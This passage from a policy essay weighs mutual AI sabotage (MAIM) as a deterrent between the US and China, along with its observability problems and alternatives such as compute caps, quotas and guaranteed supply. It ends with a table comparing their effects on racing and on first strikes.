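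Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens an attack before the rival has harmed anyone. Under MAIM, governments would therefore need to know when a project had become dangerous enough to attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that they could, because AI development has unclear red lines and rivals can see little of it.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service. The US government might mistake the stockpiling for a race to superintelligence and order sabotage. It might also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms, as many US officials missed DeepSeek's progress before January 2025. Each side would know that the other might attack on poor evidence, which would give both a reason to attack first.

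Sabotage might not work. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can also continue from an earlier copy of a sabotaged model. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

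Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Their clearest red line is fully automated AI research. One critic thinks such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that rivals would have months or years to intervene under most projections. If they are wrong about the timing, their safeguards would probably be too slow.

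They argue more convincingly that much of the danger comes from the race itself. A government that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance would consider sabotage even if no one had published a doctrine for it. They also warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer war to being left behind. A bargain between the United States and China would do little to reassure Russia.

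MIRI proposes making deterrence easier to manage by setting the red line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of compute. A cap on compute would then set a threshold for sabotage that other states could check. They could also respond before anyone had trained a dangerous model, though on weaker evidence of bad intent.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while protecting their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. A state that could survive a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to panic. But resilience works against MAIM, because a threat of sabotage works only if rivals can damage data centres. Mueller acknowledges in the earlier collection that a state can't maximise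 both its own protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals.

Mazarr sees no sign so far that either government expects a sudden, decisive defeat in AI. If he is right, neither has much reason to attack yet, and the lack of sabotage doesn't show that the threat of it works as a deterrent.

### Comparing the arrangements

There is little direct evidence about how compute agreements affect the risk of war. The table marks an effect "observed" if events support it and "inferred" if only argument does.

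| Arrangement | Effect on racing in peacetime | Effect on striking first in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Futures on chip rental | Little (inferred) | Little (inferred) |
| US caps on chips and rented capacity | Slow China's access to American chips but encourage Chinese substitutes (observed) | Could make Beijing fear lasting inferiority (inferred) |
| Inference quotas | Less racing if states trust the count (inferred) | Little help, since states can switch chips to military work within days (inferred) |
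| Government reserves and reserve ratios | Rivals may match them (inferred) | Dispersal helps and concentration hurts (inferred, though Iran's attacks on data centres are observed) |
| Fixed national shares | Less racing while both sides accept the ranking (observed for battleships, inferred for compute) | Depends on how quickly either side could exceed its share (inferred) |
| Ceilings on training runs | Less racing to train larger models, more work on algorithms and inference (inferred) | Helps if breakout is slow, hurts if it is fast (inferred) |
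| Guaranteed supply | Less reason to build a separate industry (inferred) | Helps only if supply continues in the crisis (inferred) |
| Threats of sabotage | Restraint if states believe them, secrecy if they don't (inferred) | More pressure to attack early (inferred) |

The effect of US caps is hard to isolate, because China wanted its own chip industry before the controls began. The naval treaty is clearer evidence that a ratio can restrain an arms race for a time, at least in the types of ship the treaty limited most strictly.

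Guaranteed supply could make conflict less likely in peacetime but more likely in a crisis. A country that trusted the guarantee might rent most of its compute abroad and build little of its own. If relations then broke down, its leaders would expect the supplier to cut off its access, and they might act sooner, while they could still use the chips. Chips installed at home would create less of this pressure, but they would leave the country with more compute if it decided to break the agreement.
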